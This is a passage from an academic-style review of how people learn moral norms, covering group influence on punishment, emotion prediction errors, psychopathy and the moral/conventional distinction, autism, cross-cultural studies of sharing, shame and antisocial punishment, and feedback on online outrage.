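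In the second experiment, participants chose first, so they couldn't see what the current group wanted. They still punished more if an earlier group had been punitive about a similarly unfair split. The effect was only about a quarter as large on the statistical model's scale, but it did not depend significantly on how long ago the earlier group had voted. This suggests people were not just copying the choices in front of them. However, both groups appeared in the same session, and the researchers did not test whether participants would still be more punitive the next day.

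People could follow the group because their own vote hardly matters, or because the group makes punishment seem more worthwhile. Son and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by modelling people's choices and reaction times. In the model, a person gathers evidence for each option until one reaches a threshold. A lower threshold means less caution, while stronger evidence for punishing means that the person values it more. The group both lowered the threshold and strengthened the evidence for punishing. It therefore acted partly by changing how much people valued punishment, although the model can't show whether they would call it morally right.

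Participants who acted as jurors on behalf of a victim responded more to the seriousness of the offence, and less to the group, than those who were victims themselves. The group also influenced decisions about assault and theft.

These participants were learning how to react to a violation, while the learner in the playground has to interpret such reactions. If onlookers copy one another, five angry reactions are weaker evidence than five independent ones. A Bayesian learner who treats the copied reactions as independent will become too confident that the act breaks a norm.

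### Whose emotion is the surprise?

A prediction error can involve feelings as well as money. In Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall's *Emotion prediction errors guide socially adaptive behaviour* (2021), participants reported their emotions while deciding whether to punish or forgive someone who had treated them unfairly. The researchers compared how an outcome felt with how the participant had expected it to feel. This comparison is close to Balkenius and colleagues' equation for valence.

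Heffner and colleagues found that errors in predicting one's own emotions help to explain people's choices beyond what the money explains. Suppose two people each expect $3 out of $10 and get $1, so both have a reward prediction error of −2. On a scale from −100 to 100, one expected to feel −10 and feels −60, an emotional error of −50. The other expected to feel −50 and also feels −60, an emotional error of only −10. A model based on money alone predicts the same behaviour from both, but the first person may be more likely to punish. In a later study, *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues recorded brain activity during social learning to see whether the two kinds of error have different signals.

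Researchers in these experiments studied the emotions of the person who has been treated unfairly and must respond. The results therefore help to explain why a victim gets angry and punishes, but not how a hitter learns from a victim's distress. To show that, researchers would have to measure what the hitter expected the victim to feel and how far the victim's actual reaction differed. The experiments also concern behaviour during the exchange, not a lasting change in anyone's norms.

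### Expecting a stranger to be angry

Ganzetti, McEllin and colleagues (2025), in *Affective observation guides expectations about others' emotional reactions to unfamiliar action outcomes*, directly studied how people predict others' feelings. Participants saw photographs of someone doing something with two objects that was either familiar, such as peeling potatoes, or puzzling, such as putting a stick in a balloon. They then saw an onlooker's face. Next, a different person did the same thing, and participants had two seconds to choose which of two expressions a new onlooker would show. The three experiments had 24, 20 and 20 participants. The table shows how often participants expected the new onlooker to be angry.

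| First onlooker's expression | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: neutral | 13% | 43% |
| Experiment 1: angry | 42% | 77% |
| Experiment 2: happy | 10% | 44% |
| Experiment 2: angry | 46% | 79% |
| Experiment 3: happy | Not tested | 29% |
| Experiment 3: angry | Not tested | 74% |

In the first experiment, seeing one stranger look angry instead of neutral multiplied the odds that participants expected anger from another by between four and five, whether the action was familiar or not. Ganzetti and colleagues say that people generalised the anger only when the action was unfamiliar, because only then did they expect it reliably more than half the time. But participants started with different expectations for the two kinds of action. They already expected hardly anyone to object to a familiar action such as peeling potatoes, and a Bayesian learner would also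 need more than one angry face to overcome that expectation.

Happy faces seemed less informative than angry ones in the second experiment, but not in the third, which included only unfamiliar actions. Ganzetti and colleagues suggest that when familiar tasks are mixed in, a smile may just mean that someone has finished the job. The change could also be due to chance. The 15-point fall, from 44% to 29%, was between two groups of 20 people and has a standard error of about 9 points.

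The adults in this experiment expected a stranger to share a reaction they had seen in someone else, as a person must do to learn a group's norm and not just one individual's dislikes. Repacholi and Meltzoff didn't test whether infants expected anger from anyone but the woman who had shown it. However, the adults made each prediction seconds after seeing the first face, and some may have just picked the expression that matched it. The experimenters also didn't ask them whether it was wrong to put a stick in a balloon, or give them the chance to do it.

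## Clinical studies of people who respond weakly to others' distress

Clinical researchers can study people who seem to respond weakly to others' distress. If people learn not to hurt others from victims' cries, those who respond weakly should learn this less well. Researchers cannot test the idea by having children hurt their playmates for years.

Most of the evidence concerns *psychopathy*, a condition in which people feel little guilt, empathy or attachment and often behave impulsively and antisocially. Researchers usually measure it with a checklist that gives a total score and separate scores for facets such as callousness and impulsiveness. Several psychiatric conditions make people more likely to lash out when threatened or frustrated. Blair (2007) points out in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* that people with psychopathy are also more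 likely to hurt others to get something they want, as a mugger does.

### How a cry could teach restraint

The psychologist James Blair built an influential theory of psychopathy around the victim's distress. In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair considers what kind of punishment could teach a child not to hit. A smack from a parent would teach this poorly, because it seldom follows the blow immediately and never comes when the parent is out. The child is more likely to learn to fear the parent than to avoid hitting. The victim's distress, by contrast, comes immediately and almost every time.

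According to the theory, people naturally find others' sadness and fear unpleasant, much as they dislike a loud noise. When a child hits someone, or watches someone else do it, the child comes to associate hitting with the unpleasant feeling caused by the victim's distress. Eventually, just thinking about hitting brings back some of that feeling. Blair's 2007 article proposes that the amygdala learns this association and that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex uses the expected distress to guide the person towards a different act. In psychopathy, Blair argues, neither region works properly, so people have less reason to hold back when they would gain from hurting someone.

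Under the prediction-error update, a weak response to distress could keep a child from learning to stop hitting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a toy is worth 2 and the victim's cry −3. The value of hitting settles at −1, and the child stops. If the cry is worth only −0.5, the value settles at 1.5, and the child keeps hitting however often it hears the cry.

A learner could have this problem because others' distress doesn't bother it much, or because it learns poorly from unpleasant outcomes in general. There is some evidence for both. Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* describes a 1997 experiment in which Blair and colleagues showed people pictures and measured changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal. Men with psychopathy responded less than other men to crying faces, but no differently to threatening pictures, which included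 a snake and an angry face. This points to a specific problem with others' distress. But Blair also reviews experiments in which nobody else was in distress, and in these, offenders with psychopathy responded less while waiting for an electric shock and had trouble learning which of their responses would bring a penalty.

Blair thinks people with psychopathy are better at picking up conventions than moral norms, which would be unexpected if they learned badly from all punishment. They seem to recognise breaches of convention and social blunders normally, possibly because the brain region that responds to other people's anger still works. In the hitting scene, such a person might learn little from the victim's cry but still learn from the onlooker's anger. He would then have much more reason to hold back when someone was watching than when nobody was.

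### Telling hitting from talking in class

Blair's theory also offers an explanation of why people think a teacher can permit talking in class but not hitting: hitting upsets the victim even when the teacher allows it. The theory predicts that someone who doesn't respond to distress will see less difference between rules against talking and rules against hitting.

Blair tested this prediction on adult offenders in 1995, using eight short stories set in a school. In four of them, a child hurt someone, took something or damaged property, for example by smashing the school piano, and in the rest a child broke a convention, for example by talking in class. Dolan and Fullam used the same stories in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (2010). They asked whether each act was OK, how bad it was and why, and whether it would be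 OK if the teacher said anybody could do it. According to their summary of Blair's results, offenders with psychopathy treated breaches of convention like moral transgressions and mentioned the victim's welfare less often than other offenders did.

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out, however, that Blair's sample was small and that the offenders with psychopathy tended to say that no transgression would be acceptable, no matter who allowed it. If hitting had never come to feel wrong to them, we would expect them to treat it as a breach of convention. Instead, they tended to treat breaches of convention, such as talking in class, as moral wrongs. They may have condemned everything to make a good impression.

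Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made this strategy harder by giving 109 imprisoned offenders a forced choice between the two categories. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but his IQ did. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

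Levy criticises the forced-choice format and notes that offenders who scored high on the emotional facet of psychopathy did perform worse. This facet matters most for Blair's theory, because the total score also counts traits such as impulsiveness that may have little to do with responses to others' distress. But the more facets researchers test, the more likely they are to find a link by chance. Good performance would also be limited evidence of moral learning, since an offender could sort the acts by remembering what other people say about them.

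Dolan and Fullam's results partly support Blair. They tested 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure institutions in north-west England, all with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent antisocial behaviour. Under the usual rules, boys with high psychopathy scores distinguished the two kinds of transgression as well as the others did. When they imagined that the teacher allowed the acts, they distinguished them less than boys with medium scores did. If psychopathy steadily weakened the distinction, the gap between high and low scorers should have been larger still, but Dolan and Fullam report a difference only between high and medium scorers.

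### Small differences on other moral tests

Researchers have also used moral dilemmas to look for a deficit. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. In some studies, participants said whether they would kill one person to save several, for example by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train. In others, they ranked reasons for and against an act, such as stealing medicine for a dying wife.

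Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with willingness to sacrifice the one person and at 0.10 with less principled reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in people's choices and about 1% in their reasoning. Neither test directly measures what someone has learned from victims' distress. A participant who would push the man may be unmoved by his fear, or may care a great deal about the people on the track.

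Questions about particular moral concerns are more informative. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 men how strongly they supported five areas of morality. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but no less to authority, group loyalty or purity. Blair's theory would predict roughly this pattern, because people can often break norms of authority or loyalty without visibly hurting anyone.

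Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that people with more psychopathic traits differed from others in how they judged frightening someone, but hardly at all in how they judged physically hurting someone. The researchers think standard dilemmas miss such differences because they test abstract principles instead of judgements about causing distress. But physical injury causes distress too, so Blair's theory seems to predict differences in both. Perhaps everyone hears so often that hitting is wrong that they know it without feeling anything, while adults say less about frightening people.

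### Children who show little guilt

Adults have had decades to learn from explicit rules what they failed to learn from victims' distress, so a deficit might be easier to see in children. Clinicians do not diagnose psychopathy in childhood, so researchers instead study *callous-unemotional traits*, which include a lack of guilt, empathy and concern for others. *Understanding the development of psychopathy* (Viding and McCrory, 2018) reports that children with these traits have a higher risk of psychopathy as adults. The traits can also appear early. *Annual Research Review*, a 2025 survey of research on early conduct problems, describes a study of low-income families in which conduct problems decreased between the ages of two and four in most children but increased in those with callous-unemotional traits.

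Parents seem to have less influence on these children. Blair cites a 1997 study by Wootton and colleagues in which parenting that encouraged empathy was associated with less antisocial behaviour in most children, but not in those with the emotional problems typical of psychopathy. The reason may be that pointing out the victim's tears, as Hoffman recommended, works only if the tears bother the child. A warm relationship with the mother might still help, as it seemed to with Kochanska's fearless toddlers.

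Blair also reports that children with psychopathic tendencies have trouble learning which responses to withhold to avoid a penalty and recognising sad and fearful faces. The second finding suggests that they could fail to recognise another person's distress, which they would need to do before they could associate it with the action that caused it.

Recent evidence from adults gives less support to the idea of a particular difficulty with fearful faces. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (2024) compared how quickly 21 offenders with psychopathy and 43 without it responded to faces with different expressions. The results were almost six times as likely if psychopathy did not change how expression affected speed as they were if it did. However, a person can respond quickly to a fearful face without being troubled by it.

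Brain imaging hasn't settled the question either. Sackris compares two meta-analyses. One found reduced amygdala activity in psychopathy, but the other, of 25 studies, did not. They shared 16 studies, so the disagreement may come from the methods of analysis. Blair's theory of learning could be right even if he has chosen the wrong part of the brain, but in that case the scans don't independently support it.

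Children may also have callous-unemotional traits for different reasons. Gao, Guariguata and Kofler (2025) studied 340 children aged eight to ten in *Variants of Callous–Unemotional Traits in Middle Childhood* and separated a low-anxiety variant from a high-anxiety one. The low-anxiety variant fits Blair's theory better, because children who rarely feel anxious may also learn little from unpleasant outcomes. Researchers who combine the two variants could underestimate the problem in one of them.

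Age could also hide a deficit. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits differ from others in a wider range of moral concerns than adults with such traits do. For example, they were also more willing to defy authority and violate group norms, which a weak response to victims' distress can't easily explain. The summary suggests that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may get better at giving acceptable answers.

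### Autism and Kennett's argument

Blair reported in 1996 that autistic children distinguish moral transgressions from breaches of convention, even though many autistic people find it hard to read others' expressions. This suggests that children don't have to read expressions well to learn that hitting is wrong. Blair later used the result to argue that the distinction doesn't depend on abstract reasoning, because autistic children often have difficulty with planning and other forms of mental control.

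In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett (2002) concludes that a lack of empathy doesn't seem enough to make someone amoral. Psychopaths are commonly thought to be amoral because they lack empathy. But psychologists have said that autistic people lack empathy too, and it is far from clear that they are amoral.

Kennett argues that autistic people's moral thinking supports Kant's view of morality over Hume's. Hume thought moral concern grows out of sympathy with other people's feelings, while Kant thought it comes from recognising reasons that apply to everyone, including oneself. On a Kantian view, a woman who can't tell from a colleague's face that he is upset may still refuse to cheat him, because she sees that she could not accept a rule that let everyone cheat.

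One reply is that "empathy" covers two abilities, working out what someone feels and being moved by it, and that autism mainly affects the first. An autistic child may miss a slight frown but become very upset when a playmate screams, and the scream could be enough for the learning that Blair describes. In that case, autistic people's moral concern could still grow out of sympathy, and Kennett's comparison would not favour Kant over Hume. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) questions the evidence that autistic people have an empathy deficit at all, and criticises philosophers who infer from this supposed deficit that autistic people are not full moral agents.

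These replies don't refute all of Kennett's argument. A person evidently doesn't need to read faces quickly to care about others, and someone who misses an expression can still learn from hearing "that hurt". The school stories can't show how autistic children learned that hitting is wrong, because adults have usually told them so and explained why. A better test would use unfamiliar acts, like those with made-up names that Smetana described to preschoolers, especially if only the victim's face revealed the harm. Autistic children might then misclassify an act because they missed the expression, but classify it correctly once someone explained the harm.

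### Knowing a norm, caring about it and acting on it

Someone who keeps playing a rough game after another player has stopped enjoying it may not have noticed that the other player is unhappy, or may have noticed but not seen it as a reason to stop. The first problem is more typical of autism and the second of psychopathy, though the behaviour looks the same. Telling the person that the other player is unhappy should help a great deal in the first case and much less in the second.

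Several researchers think that people with psychopathy know moral norms but don't care about them. Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) found that offenders with psychopathy judged moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that psychopathic traits were linked to what people said they would do, but not to their moral judgements. A participant can therefore judge that pushing a man off a footbridge to save others is wrong and still say that they would do it.

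Knowing moral norms and caring about them may not be fully separate, however. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits understood society's norms perfectly, the traits should have been linked only to the personal answers. The results suggested that these people differed in both their own standards and their understanding of what society accepts. A person who doesn't care about a norm may also pay less attention when others show what it covers.

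Acting on a norm also requires some self-control. Because people with psychopathy are often impulsive, a crime alone doesn't show that the offender was indifferent to the victim. The offender may have cared a little but acted before thinking.

Lawyers have used evidence about psychopathy to argue that offenders are less responsible for their crimes. In 2009, when Brian Dugan faced the death penalty, the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl told the jury that emotion probably did not inform Dugan's choices the way it informs other people's. Sackris thinks courts should be very sceptical of such arguments, because researchers have not shown that people with psychopathy are unable to make moral judgements.

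## Comparisons between societies

Cross-cultural researchers usually compare people who may learn in much the same way but grew up in different surroundings. Philosophers cite the moral differences they find in debates about relativism. These differences may arise because children in two societies see adults behave differently, meet different reactions to the same behaviour, or draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Different evidence could be enough on its own. Oliveira and colleagues used one learning method to train artificial agents on examples from two cultural groups, and the agents learned different norms.

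### When children begin to share like local adults

*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17 in eight societies, including Berlin and the Hadza, who live by foraging in Tanzania. Each participant chose between a tray with one reward for themselves and one for an anonymous peer, and a tray with two rewards for themselves and none for the peer. Sharing therefore meant giving up a reward, and the peer was not there to complain if the participant kept both.

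Before choosing, participants watched a video of a local adult talking about the two options. All the adults, and some of the children, heard that both were "OK". About 54% of the adults in Phoenix, Arizona, then shared, compared with 20% of Hadza adults and 20% of Shuar adults in Ecuador. Adults were more likely to share if they thought sharing was more correct, and also if other people in their society tended to think so.

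Young children's choices did not match those of local adults. In Berlin and in La Plata, Argentina, adults shared the most but young children shared the least. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight, and this resemblance became reliable at nine or ten. The researchers compared children of different ages rather than following the same children over time.

Pune, India, and the island of Tanna in Vanuatu were exceptions, with older children sharing less than adults did. Only about half the adults there shared, and they were also evenly divided over whether sharing was more correct, so the children may have had no clear norm to follow. Adults in Phoenix also shared about half the time, but far more of them considered sharing correct, and children there did become more like the adults. Perhaps children rely on what adults approve of when adults' behaviour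 is mixed. Across all the societies, however, House and colleagues could not separate the influence of adults' choices from that of their judgements, so the children could have been learning the descriptive norm, the injunctive norm or both.

### Being told what is right

In six of the societies, the researchers randomly assigned other children to a video in which the adult said either that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, or the reverse. Compared with the neutral video, hearing that sharing was right multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3, and hearing that it was wrong cut them by almost two thirds. A child with a 30% chance of sharing after the neutral video would have a chance of about 65% after the first message and 14% after the second.

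A statistical model in which children in every society responded in the same way fitted the data better than one with a separate pattern of development for each society. This supports the idea that children learn in similar ways and end up with different norms because the adults around them hold different norms. But the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences, because only 58 Shuar children took part, or about 19 for each video.

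The timing seemed to vary between societies. Children in Berlin and Phoenix responded reliably to the videos by age four, while children elsewhere did so from about six or seven. But the youngest children tested among the Shuar and the Wichí of Argentina were already about six and a half, so the results give little evidence of when the response begins in those two groups.

House and colleagues argue that in middle childhood, children become more willing to give something up to follow a norm, and that this makes their sharing more like that of local adults. The evidence that they become more willing is modest. Children's response to the generous video grew somewhat with age, but their response to the selfish one did not. Four-year-olds in Berlin and Phoenix may also have taken the video as a sign of what adults wanted from them, in which case they were predicting a reaction and had not necessarily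 accepted a rule. Because the adult stated the rule, the experiment measured how children respond to instruction, not how they learn from watching people share.

Other findings on sharing conflict about when societies begin to differ. *How to become good* describes an earlier study with the same kind of choice, in which societies varied widely only once children were around seven to nine. But *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that three- and five-year-olds in seven cultures already differed when they divided six or seven pieces of food between themselves and an experimenter. In four of the cultures, the children's most common response was to keep everything. Both findings could be right if young children differ for reasons largely unrelated to local norms, such as how comfortable they are with an experimenter, and come to resemble local adults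 only later.

In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies were given the chance to punish selfishness towards someone else. They began to do so in middle childhood, and the change with age looked similar across the societies. Helping may start earlier than punishment. *Evidence for proactive and reactive helping in two- to five-year-olds* cites research in which young children from diverse cultures were similarly inclined to help and share, then adjusted to local norms as they approached adolescence. *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* (Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the children helped in different ways.

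### Fear, shame and compassion

Adults in different societies may object to the same act but try to make children feel different emotions about it. Röttger-Rössler, Scheidecker and colleagues (2015), in *Learning (by) Feeling*, use the term *socializing emotions* for emotions that direct people towards their culture's norms. They compared the Bara of Madagascar with the Tao, who live on an island off Taiwan. Bara adults mainly evoke fear in children who misbehave, whereas Tao adults evoke anxiety and shame.

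The same research project included the Minangkabau of Indonesia, a country where people attach great importance to *malu*, or shame. Röttger-Rössler, in *The Eyes of the Others*, quotes an Indonesian student who went home after five years in Germany and realised he had forgotten how to "see myself only through the eyes of the others". If his account is accurate, an adult can lose some of the habit of feeling shame after a few years among people who expect it less.

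Children also learn from their parents' words what kind of problem they have caused. Literary Hub's *What science can tell us about how we express ourselves* gives several examples. Bara parents who tell a child to show *tahotsy*, a kind of fear, are teaching the child to obey people of higher rank. On the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, a mother whose son throws a piece of coral at his two-year-old cousin may call on him to show *fago*, an emotion that involves taking care of someone. European American and German parents often talk about anger, and with it blame, fairness and standing up for one's rights.

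The Ifaluk mother's response resembles Hoffman's induction because it directs the boy's attention to his cousin. If Hoffman was right, children should learn more concern for victims from this response than from the Bara's use of fear.

### Shame in seven Taiwanese families

For *Across Time and Beyond Skin*, Fung and Chen (2001) filmed seven middle-class families in Taipei for 108 hours in total, when the children were between two and a half and four years old. They counted 338 events in which someone tried to make the child feel ashamed, about three an hour. Adults told children that nobody would want to be friends with them, threatened to go to the park without them, compared them with better-behaved siblings, or called them names such as "crying devil". The parents also reasoned with their children, bargained with them and distracted them.

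In about a fifth of these events, the adult brought up a past misdeed, occasionally from a year or more earlier, when the child had not just done anything wrong. A model-free learner would associate the scolding with whatever it was doing at the time. To learn from the scolding, the child has to remember the earlier act and understand that the adult is talking about it. Language therefore lets parents react to a single act many times, and lets siblings and visitors learn from a misdeed they never saw.

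Adults also brought in other people's opinions. Fung and Chen divided the events into 507 episodes. In 46% of them, an adult invoked somebody else as a judge of the child or compared the child with a better-behaved peer. When one boy was riding his bike indoors, his mother told him that the head of his school would reproach her for allowing it, as the head had once done when he and his brother skipped their nap. The boy could learn from this that people outside the family also disapprove, and that his mother would share the blame.

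If parents keep mentioning what teachers, neighbours and strangers would think, a child may come to expect disapproval even when alone. The child could then refrain from hurting others in private while caring only about reputation. Private restraint is therefore weaker evidence of concern for the victim in children who have often heard such remarks.

Fung and Chen had no comparison group, so their figures don't show that Taiwanese parents use shame more often than parents elsewhere. Filming may have increased the number of shaming events, because the researcher accounted for 35% of the judges parents invoked ("Auntie is laughing at you"). The families ranged from 1.3 to 5.2 such events an hour, although they all lived in one city and belonged to the same social class.

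Children can also object to how adults correct them. Science News' *Morality Play* describes work by the psychologist Charles Helwig, who asked children about a mother whose son, Xiaoming, had pushed another child. A boy in a Chinese village said that Xiaoming would "weep painfully in a corner" if his mother told him she loved him less. Other children in rural China, Chinese cities and Canada generally agreed that shaming and threats to withdraw love were hurtful. Helwig infers that universal concerns, such as disapproval of harming others, shape moral development much more than cultural values do. His results show that children don't automatically approve of the discipline common around them, but a child who dislikes being shamed can still learn from it what other people condemn.

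Adults in different countries also interpret emotional reactions in broadly similar ways. In *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, participants in Germany, Israel, Greece and the United States saw a group react with anger, sadness or a neutral expression, and rated how likely it was that someone had violated a norm. Their ratings averaged 3.8 for anger, 3.2 for sadness and 2.2 for the neutral expression. Participants in Greece, however, treated anger and sadness as about equally strong signs of a violation.

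### Punishing people who contribute

So far, the adults who reacted were trying to teach a norm, but people also impose sanctions for other reasons, and a learner could then draw the wrong lesson. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Students played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. Players would each get 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

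The students also played a version in which they could punish one another after seeing each person's contribution. Each token a player spent on punishment took three tokens from the target. Nobody found out who had punished them.

In every city, students punished people who had contributed less than they had, and at least a few also punished people who had contributed as much or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this second kind *antisocial punishment*. In some cities it was about as harsh as the punishment of low contributors. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for the three cities with the least antisocial punishment and the three with the most.

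| City | Antisocial punishment | Contribution when nobody could punish | Contribution when players could punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Least of the 16 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | Low | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | Low | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | High | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | High | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | Most of the 16 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Antisocial punishment can undo the benefit of sanctions. Before any punishment, a player who contributes all 20 tokens earns 12 fewer than one who keeps everything. If the other players together spend 6 tokens punishing a player who keeps everything, that player loses 18, so contributing is better by 6 tokens. But if they also spend 3 tokens punishing a full contributor, that player loses 9, and keeping everything becomes better by 3. A learner guided only by rewards would then learn to stop contributing, even though the group still punishes low contributors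 twice as severely as full contributors.

The students' behaviour partly fits this reasoning. In cities with more antisocial punishment, low contributors raised their contributions less after being punished. Within the same city, groups contributed about 1.3 tokens less for each additional point of antisocial punishment. But students in cities with a lot of antisocial punishment had also contributed less in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so some of the difference must have existed before the experiment. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no reliable difference in the other five, so antisocial punishment seems mostly to have offset what students could have learned from sanctions.

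Herrmann and colleagues think that in most cities, revenge is a likely reason for punishing generous players. Students who had just lost tokens to punishment were more likely to punish people who had contributed at least as much as they had. They could not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Other students may have resented do-gooders for making them look bad, disliked anyone who stood out, or wanted to end up with more than the others.

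The motive for a punishment affects what an observer should conclude from it. A student who punishes for revenge may still believe that everyone ought to contribute, so someone who sees only the punishment could infer a norm against generosity that nobody in the group holds.

Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Students who expect the authorities to treat people unfairly may be more willing to take revenge themselves. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy instead, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China doesn't fit this explanation, because students in Chengdu rarely punished high contributors. With only 16 groups of students, many features of a country could appear to explain the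 pattern.

### Which reactions people consider appropriate

In the survey study *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) found that in societies where people consider confrontation and ostracism less appropriate, they tend to consider gossip more appropriate. This could change who learns from a violation. Someone who is confronted for breaking a norm finds out about the disapproval immediately. When people gossip instead, the offender may hear nothing, while those who hear the gossip learn what the offender did and what they are supposed to think of it. In a society that favours gossip, children who listen to adults talk could therefore learn more from other people's violations than from their own.

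Emotions also influence which sanctions people accept. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* reports that this influence is especially strong in societies that value individual autonomy. Participants rated responses to five violations: an animated agent using up a common resource, and four out-of-place behaviours, such as singing in a library or listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Most of these violations hurt nobody seriously, so the ratings are better evidence of how people enforce conventions than of how they respond to physical violence.

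*Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) compared 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. Chinese participants felt more uncomfortable about uncivil behaviour than British participants did, considered the offenders more immoral and exerted more social control over them. If people act as their survey answers suggest, a child who behaves uncivilly in China will get more frequent or stronger reactions than one in Britain, and could learn the norm faster without being a better learner.

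Norms also change while people are learning them. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a shift that could lead grandparents and parents to react differently to the same behaviour. If a grandmother objects to something that a child's parents ignore, the child may be getting evidence about two generations' norms, and would be wrong to average them into one.

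### Separating culture from learning

The students in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment were similar in age and had middle-class backgrounds, so differences between the cities are less likely to reflect differences in age or wealth. But students in Muscat may not behave like Omani farmers, or even like their own parents. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) argues that if costly punishment is to explain human cooperation in general, researchers must also find it outside student populations.

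The same procedure may mean different things in different societies. House and colleagues had their scripts translated into each local language and then back to check them, but a word for "right" can still carry more authority in one language than in another. The Hadza did not understand the tokens that stood for rewards elsewhere, so the researchers gave them sweets directly and shortened the session. Rating scales are also hard to compare, since people in some countries may avoid the extremes. Someone who has never been to a cinema can only guess how annoying it is when a person reads a newspaper there.

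Averages also hide differences within a society. Adults in Pune and on Tanna were split over sharing, and one Taipei family used shame four times as often as another. In *Parents, Caregivers, and Peers*, Scheidecker draws on his work in rural Madagascar to object to research that treats parents as the main influence on young children. Other caregivers and children matter there too. A Bara child may learn to fear its elders but pick up quite different norms from playmates.

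Even a clear difference in behaviour between societies doesn't show that children learned the behaviour from the acts and reactions around them, because societies also differ in wealth, schooling, family size and exposure to violence. House and colleagues cite a study in which children who had lived through civil war between the ages of 7 and 12 shared more equally, while those exposed between 3 and 6 did not. The timing fits the idea that middle childhood is important for learning to share, but war changes so much in a child's life that the cause is hard to identify.

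Researchers could test whether children in different societies learn differently by showing them all the same unfamiliar act and an onlooker's reaction to it. They could vary whether the onlooker got angry, looked sad or gossiped about the act afterwards, then see whether the children copied it in private. If children everywhere drew the same conclusions, differences in what they see and hear at home would more convincingly explain the differences between their norms.

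## Field studies of norms that change with the social setting

Researchers can see the influence of other people's acts and reactions more easily when these change around the same person than when comparing different societies. For example, a social media post may suddenly attract hundreds of likes, well-known pupils may come out against fighting, or a court may change who is allowed to marry.

Suppose a boy who used to cheer at playground fights stops cheering. He may still enjoy fights but have noticed that cheering no longer makes him popular, in which case only what he expresses has changed. He may have found out that most of his classmates dislike fights, which changes his belief about others but not necessarily his own opinion. Or he may have come to think that fighting is wrong. Field researchers often measure only one or two of these changes.

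### Likes and shares as rewards for outrage

Someone who posts an angry message about a stranger's behaviour is sanctioning the stranger, and other users can reward the message with likes and shares. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady, Molly Crockett and two colleagues asked whether these rewards teach people to express more outrage, meaning anger and disgust at a perceived breach of a moral norm.

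The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find outrage in far more tweets than anyone could read. They trained it on 26,000 tweets about incidents that had caused an uproar in the United States, such as Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court. Experts and paid annotators, all trained to recognise the features of outrage, had labelled these tweets. The researchers then ran the classifier on the full Twitter histories of 7,331 people who had posted about the incidents, about 12.7 million tweets.

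According to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* (2021), users whose outrage earned double the average number of likes and retweets were 2 to 3% more likely to express outrage the next day. If this is a relative increase, a 20% chance of expressing outrage would rise to 20.6% at most. Such small increases could add up over months of posting, but the estimate covers only one day.

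People in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage overall, but likes and retweets influenced people in moderate networks more, as Axios' *Online outrage's feedback loop* (2021) also reports. A Bayesian learner would behave the same way. Suppose a burst of likes is three times as probable in a network that welcomes outrage as in one that doesn't. After such a burst, an undecided user should go from 50% to 75% confident that their network welcomes outrage, while a user who sees outrage all day and is already 90% confident should only go up to about 96%.

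Feedback had less effect on people who had been on Twitter longer. The British Psychological Society suggests that they become desensitised to feedback. They may also have learned roughly how many likes their outrage will get, which would make their prediction errors smaller.

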